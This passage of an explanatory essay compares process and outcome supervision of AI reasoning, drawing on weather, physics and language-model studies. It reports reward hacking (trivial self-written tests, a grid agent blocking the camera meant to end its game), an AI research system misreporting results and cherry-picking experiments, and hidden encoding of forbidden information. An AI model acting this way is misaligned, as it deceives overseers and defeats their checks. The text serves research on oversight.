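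With DINGO, checking an answer takes much longer than producing it. Reweighting requires simulating a signal for every proposal, so a full analysis on 64 processor cores takes up to an hour with the faster signal model and about ten hours with the slower one. Standard software would need several months per event with the slower model, so DINGO is still far faster even with the check included.

### When hybrids fail

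Reweighting requires a trusted forward model. Physicists can calculate the signal from two black holes of given masses, but nobody has an equation for the camera images a pedestrian would produce if she intended to cross the road. Engineers therefore have no likelihood against which to check a driving network's prediction of her intention.

A check can also take as much computation as the method it was meant to replace. To reach 500 effective samples, DINGO needs 5,000 simulated signals at 10% efficiency, but 500,000 at 0.1%. Dax and colleagues put the efficiency of standard software about a hundred times below DINGO's typical 10%, so at 0.1% DINGO loses most of its advantage. It can still spread the work over many processors, but checking takes the most computation for the hardest events, where people most need it.

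The third danger is that a learned part with enough freedom can absorb errors in the physics and so hide them. Limiting its contribution reduces how much error it can hide, but also how much it can correct. NeuralGCM's network can add any rate of change it learns in training, while MarsNet's extra term has a strict limit. Mengwall and Battalio suggest using that limited term as a diagnostic, because the named physics may leave out a process wherever the term stays large.

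## What does this imply for supervising how an AI system reaches its answers?

MarsNet's designers could limit its learned term because they could write down most of the physics around it. Nobody can write down equations for answering a medical question or running a research project. Language models now do such work, and they often write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can train or judge them by those steps, which is called process supervision, or by the final result alone, which is called outcome supervision. The lessons from weather and chemistry apply here only as far as a written reasoning step resembles a physical quantity such as temperature or energy.

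### The case for judging steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for process supervision in 2022. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, people divide a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning in each part. At the other end, training optimises the whole system for its final results.

One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope. Astronomers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to rely on, but they expected it to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and engineers had built it from well-understood modules. Archaeologists similarly can't watch anyone make the first stone tools, but they can date the sediment layer around them from the magnetism of its minerals.

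Their AI example is deciding whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system would first make the question precise and search for studies. It would check each study's risk of bias, whether the participants resembled this person, and whether the study was a randomised trial. It would then discard the weak studies and summarise the rest. Someone can check whether a study was a randomised trial without knowing whether supplements work.

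They expect that process supervision can work where outcomes arrive too late or never, as in forecasts for decades ahead, where a track record also helps least. They also expect it to give a system less opportunity to raise its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

Ought also warns that developers can "almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single measure, but that such training soon destroys the meaning of the components. The gauge's thermometer and the video system's motion estimates changed in this way. Ought expects the change to be hard to reverse once developers have settled on an architecture. As a defence, it proposes an evaluator inside the system that rejects any change that improves the overall score but makes a component's role less clear.

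The post calls process supervision "safety by construction", which goes too far, because people can understand each part of a plan and still not notice what is missing from it. Every stage of the car's software in the Tempe crash had a clear role, yet the prediction stage could not represent a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

### Would separate parts be easier to check?

In comments on the post, Ivan Vendrov doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. If he knows what outcome a learned system was optimised for and in what environment, he thinks he can probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable hand-written program with thousands of lines. Testers can also search automatically for inputs that make a learned system fail. People might therefore do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome.

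Climate models support Vendrov's point about complexity, since scientists needed nearly 300 runs to find out why their own model was too warm. A commenter replied under Ought's post that a system optimised only for its outcome may misbehave in conditions unlike its training, and that its maintainers have their own reasons to worry about this. This happened with AIFS, which made worse forecasts when it started from more accurate analyses. Vendrov's way of predicting failures would have worked there only for someone who already suspected that a more accurate analysis could be a problem.

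Vendrov also asked why anyone would install an evaluator that rejects improvements, when the maintainers would be under strong pressure to optimise the whole system. He thinks separate parts are more likely to survive because they save money. For example, a company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images into motor commands, or it could combine a general vision network with a general movement network and share the cost of training both with many other users.

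Weather forecasting fits this prediction fairly well. AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather can all start from the same ECMWF analysis, so ECMWF has a reason to keep producing one even if nobody audits it. Aardvark's developers controlled the whole chain and tuned its parts jointly, for a gain of a few per cent.

### Right answers with wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on school maths problems. For outcome supervision, they had a language model generate many solutions to each problem and trained it on those that reached the right answer, regardless of the steps. For process supervision, they trained the same base model to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each trained model then generated 96 solutions per test problem and gave the most common answer.

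The error rates for final answers were similar, at 23.5% for outcome supervision and 22.3% for process supervision. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% from the outcome-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the process-trained model. The step-error figures are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. Counting only the errors that both raters saw lowers them to 7.9% and 4.8%.

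In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. The outcome-trained model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote nonsensically that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the correct total of 12 for two days. An error like this would confuse a pupil, but it is much less serious than a wrong calculation that happens to give the right number.

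Uesato and colleagues also trained graders, which are language models that score solutions. One learned only from labels showing whether the final answer was right, yet its scores agreed more often with human judgements of the steps (85%) than with those labels (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the grader than working out the answer itself. Training with this grader also let supervision of outcomes improve the steps indirectly. When the researchers trained the outcome model on the grader's scores instead of the final-answer check, the share of right answers with faulty steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5% (the grader also chose the best solution in both cases).

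They warn that maths is a favourable case, because a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder, competition-style problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a grader learned to predict whether each step was correct. The grader scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. The step scores also show where the solution probably went wrong, which is a simple form of fault localisation.

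Picking from many solutions, this process-trained grader chose one with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained grader and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two graders were trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Process supervision also did better in that experiment, although the labels came from the large grader instead of people.

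OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in maths. However, Lightman and colleagues used the grader only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding steps makes a model reason better. Both studies also used models that are now several generations old.

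### Can outcomes alone teach good steps?

Labelling steps takes a lot of human work, so a method that gets the same information from final scores would be valuable. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows moderately with the number of steps.

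Their method starts from past attempts at a task, each with a single total score R. It looks for a rule that gives every step its own score, so that the scores in each attempt add up to R as closely as possible:

minimise the sum over all attempts of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H − R)²

Here r₁ to r_H are the scores of the H steps. The obvious danger is that one step score can be too high and another too low while the total is right. Varied data limit the harm these errors do. Suppose a task has two steps with two options each, and the data contain all four combinations. If the errors cancel in every combination, both options for the first step must have the same error, say +1, and both options for the second must have an error of −1. The scores still rank the options within each step correctly, although the scores themselves are wrong.

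With n past attempts, the error in the predicted total score of a new strategy is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

In this formula, |R| is the number of scoring rules considered and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. C measures coverage by comparing how often the new strategy takes a particular step in a particular situation with how often the data contain that step, using the worst case. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps raises the limit 2.8-fold, and offsetting this takes eight times as many attempts.

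Coverage is hard to achieve for language models. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and past attempts chose at random. If earlier choices don't change the situation at later steps, a strategy that always takes the first option has a C of 2. But for a model that writes text, the situation includes everything it has written so far. Only about one random attempt in a million matches all 20 choices, so C is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure loses its advantage when a model chooses one word or word fragment at a time.

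The theorem also assumes that the total score is the sum of the true merits of the steps. An ordinary check of the final answer doesn't satisfy this assumption. In the gauge, a display that is right because two errors cancel gets the same score as one that is right because both stages work. The theorem is therefore about how much data a system needs to find high-scoring behaviour, and doesn't guarantee that the steps behind a right answer are sound.

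Later theory is less favourable to learning from outcomes alone. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found it nearly equivalent to learning from step-by-step feedback under a similar coverage condition, but also describes a class of problems in which it takes exponentially more data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives another lower bound on the data needed when a learner sees only a noisy, all-or-nothing result.

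Developers can also calculate step rewards from outcomes. They let a model finish a task many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds. If a step raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, its reward is 0.3. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising this difference leads to the best strategy, while using the 70% as the reward can lead to a worse one. But a nonsensical step is also rewarded if right answers tend to follow it, so these rewards don't replace a person who checks whether the step makes sense.

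*VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as the typical approach for tasks whose answers a program can check, because these rewards are reliable and hard to exploit as long as the checking program is trustworthy. Step graders are usually learned models, which can be biased and which a system can learn to fool during training. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with outcome supervision, and a research institute's summary of the theorem by Jia and colleagues treats R1's strong performance as an early confirmation of the theorem. R1 does show that outcome training can produce a capable model, but its score on final answers is little evidence of whether its steps are sound.

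### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed what a step reward depends on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action that maximises its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it maximises only

immediate reward + approval

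Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be, made without seeing its results. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. When trained using MONA with the same rewards, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

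Suppose, for example, that careful and trivial tests both earn 0.9, but the code then earns 0.6 with careful tests and 1.0 with trivial ones. Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because their total is 1.9, against 1.5 for the careful ones. MONA counts only the 0.9 when it trains the first step, so it doesn't favour tests that make the second step easier. Training the two parts of a concept bottleneck model separately has a similar effect, because the error in the final answer can't alter the concepts.

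The researchers deliberately made the language model a poor programmer so that training had something to improve. The overseer never checked how much the tests covered. MONA kept the tests useful by not rewarding the model for making them worse, but that might not be enough for a model that writes trivial tests from the start.

A simpler experiment used a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The program earned a point for pushing a block into the hole, and the camera was meant to end the game after the first block went in. A program that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in both blocks. With MONA, it pushed in one block and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the program had to look further ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a planning range that avoided the trick. The approval came from a known good strategy,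 which an overseer of a hard task wouldn't have.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In another task, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and a second step used the summary to decide on the loan. When the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a frozen model made after reading it, the summarising model learned to convey nationality through tone. This improved the decisions because the researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. Concept bottleneck models show the same kind of leakage, but here it occurred in ordinary prose.

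MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The model also still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is, and it may miss good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

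### Is written reasoning an intermediate quantity?

An intermediate quantity in a staged pipeline has a meaning of its own, and the next stage uses it. Written reasoning clearly has a meaning too, because people can read "six masks a day" and check it. It is much less certain that the model's answer depends on the written reasoning. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of a language model's reasoning may take place in its internal activations, and that the text need not represent it.

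A tester can look for this dependence by changing a step. Suppose a model has written that Tyrion uses six masks a day, and the tester changes six to seven before the model continues. If the answer for two days becomes 14, the model used the written number. If it stays at 12, the test is less informative, because the model may have either ignored the written number or corrected it.

Experiments with text passed between steps give reason for doubt. In one pipeline that Cao and colleagues studied, a model was supposed to answer from a passage, but after training on final answers, it barely responded when the passage was swapped. The loan decisions did depend on the summaries, but partly on information the summaries were supposed to leave out. A single model that writes its reasoning before its answer can bypass that reasoning more easily, because it still has the original question when it answers.

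Training on outcomes doesn't always make a model's reasoning steps visibly worse. When Uesato and colleagues took the model that had learned from human solutions and trained it further on final answers, its answer errors fell from 22.3% to 20.2%. The share of right answers with a faulty step rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which could be chance. But this measures whether the steps are correct, while the experiment with the swapped passage measures whether the model uses them, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

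The same distinction limits what process supervision can achieve. Rewarding correct steps improves the written steps, but it doesn't force the answer to depend on them. They could become clean side outputs, like the concepts in the model that predicted its answer directly from the image. The answer would depend on the steps if a separate model had to produce it from them alone. Even then, training the two models together could teach the first to encode extra information in its choice of words.

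Some networks carry out their intermediate steps by repeating a calculation on a latent state rather than in words, as MuZero does when it simulates moves. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with written reasoning, which people can supervise directly. A language model that reasons only in a latent state has no written steps to read, so an auditor has to rely on probes and interventions. If a model reasoned partly in a latent state and partly in text, the text would be an incomplete record even if every sentence in it were true.

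### Auditing automated research

A record of actions is easier to verify than a record of thoughts. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Both had to develop methods for classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. The task was invented, so the systems could not have seen its answers in their training data.

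The researchers deliberately gave some of the test examples wrong labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, a legitimate method should score about 70%, but one run of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. In several runs, the system had used only part of the data or generated its own. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention this, so a reader would have seen an excellent result on what looked like the original test.

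Both systems also let test results influence which experiment they reported. Suppose five methods are all truly 70% accurate and a system tries each on a different set of 100 test examples. By chance, the best of the five will score about 75% on average. Readers would see nothing wrong in a paper that reports only this method, but they could find all five scores in the log.

Luo and colleagues tested for this by giving each system five experiments to choose from. Normally, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the one with the worst results on the training and validation data. When the researchers reversed the test scores, giving this experiment the best one, the system chose it 49% of the time. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

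They then measured how well an auditor could detect four kinds of flaw: poorly chosen benchmarks, leaks of test data into training, misuse of performance measures, and selection of results after the fact. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given instructions for each flaw. It judged 200 projects for each kind, half of them flawed.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
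| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. Accuracy improved most for leaks of test data, from 45.5% to 80.0%. This makes sense because the code shows which data a program trained on, and a paper may not.

Even the better audit would produce many false alarms if flaws were rare. If ten of 100 projects were flawed, it would catch about eight of them but also flag 27 of the 90 sound ones. The researchers planted some of the flaws and edited the logs to match, so the logs recorded those flaws accurately. A system that has learned to hide its flaws might not produce such accurate logs. The results don't show how well human reviewers would do with the same material.

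Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The experience with the A-Lab's diffraction patterns supports this. Code has a further advantage over written reasoning because a reviewer can rerun it to check whether it produces the reported result.

### Steps without a thermometer

Training a language model's steps together on a score for the final result can change what a sub-question or summary means, just as joint training changed what the gauge's temperature meant. Developers can limit this by training the steps separately or by not using later rewards to train earlier steps, as MONA does, but this usually reduces performance somewhat.

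Most steps in an AI system's reasoning can't be checked with an independent instrument. A thermometer can check a temperature, but no instrument measures whether two medical studies are similar enough to combine. Another person or model has to judge, and may make the same mistake. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, the raters disagreed even about school maths. The outcome-trained model's right answers contained a faulty step 7.9% of the time if both raters had to see the error, and 31.7% of the time if one was enough.

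Some steps can be checked independently. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about financial reports and includes a checker that verifies intermediate arithmetic and the sources of citations without access to the correct answers. A computer can also check every line of a proof written in a formal language. These steps resemble DINGO's proposals, which physicists can test against an explicit calculation regardless of how the network produced them. But a correct calculation can still be irrelevant to the question, and deciding whether it is relevant again requires judgement.

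Training can also push a language model toward whatever its grader approves, and the grader may approve for the wrong reasons. The atmosphere model with a water corrector had a mild form of this problem, since its water budget stopped being an independent check once the corrector enforced it. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some checks out of training, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the extra programming tests that exposed trivial tests. If developers then use those extra tests to choose between models, the tests gradually become part of the training too.

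Judging steps also requires people to understand them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip. Engineers can measure a finished layout's power consumption and area, but they need detailed expertise to say whether an early placement of one component was a good idea. For such tasks, they suggest having other AI systems help people judge the steps. Those systems' judgements would need checking too.
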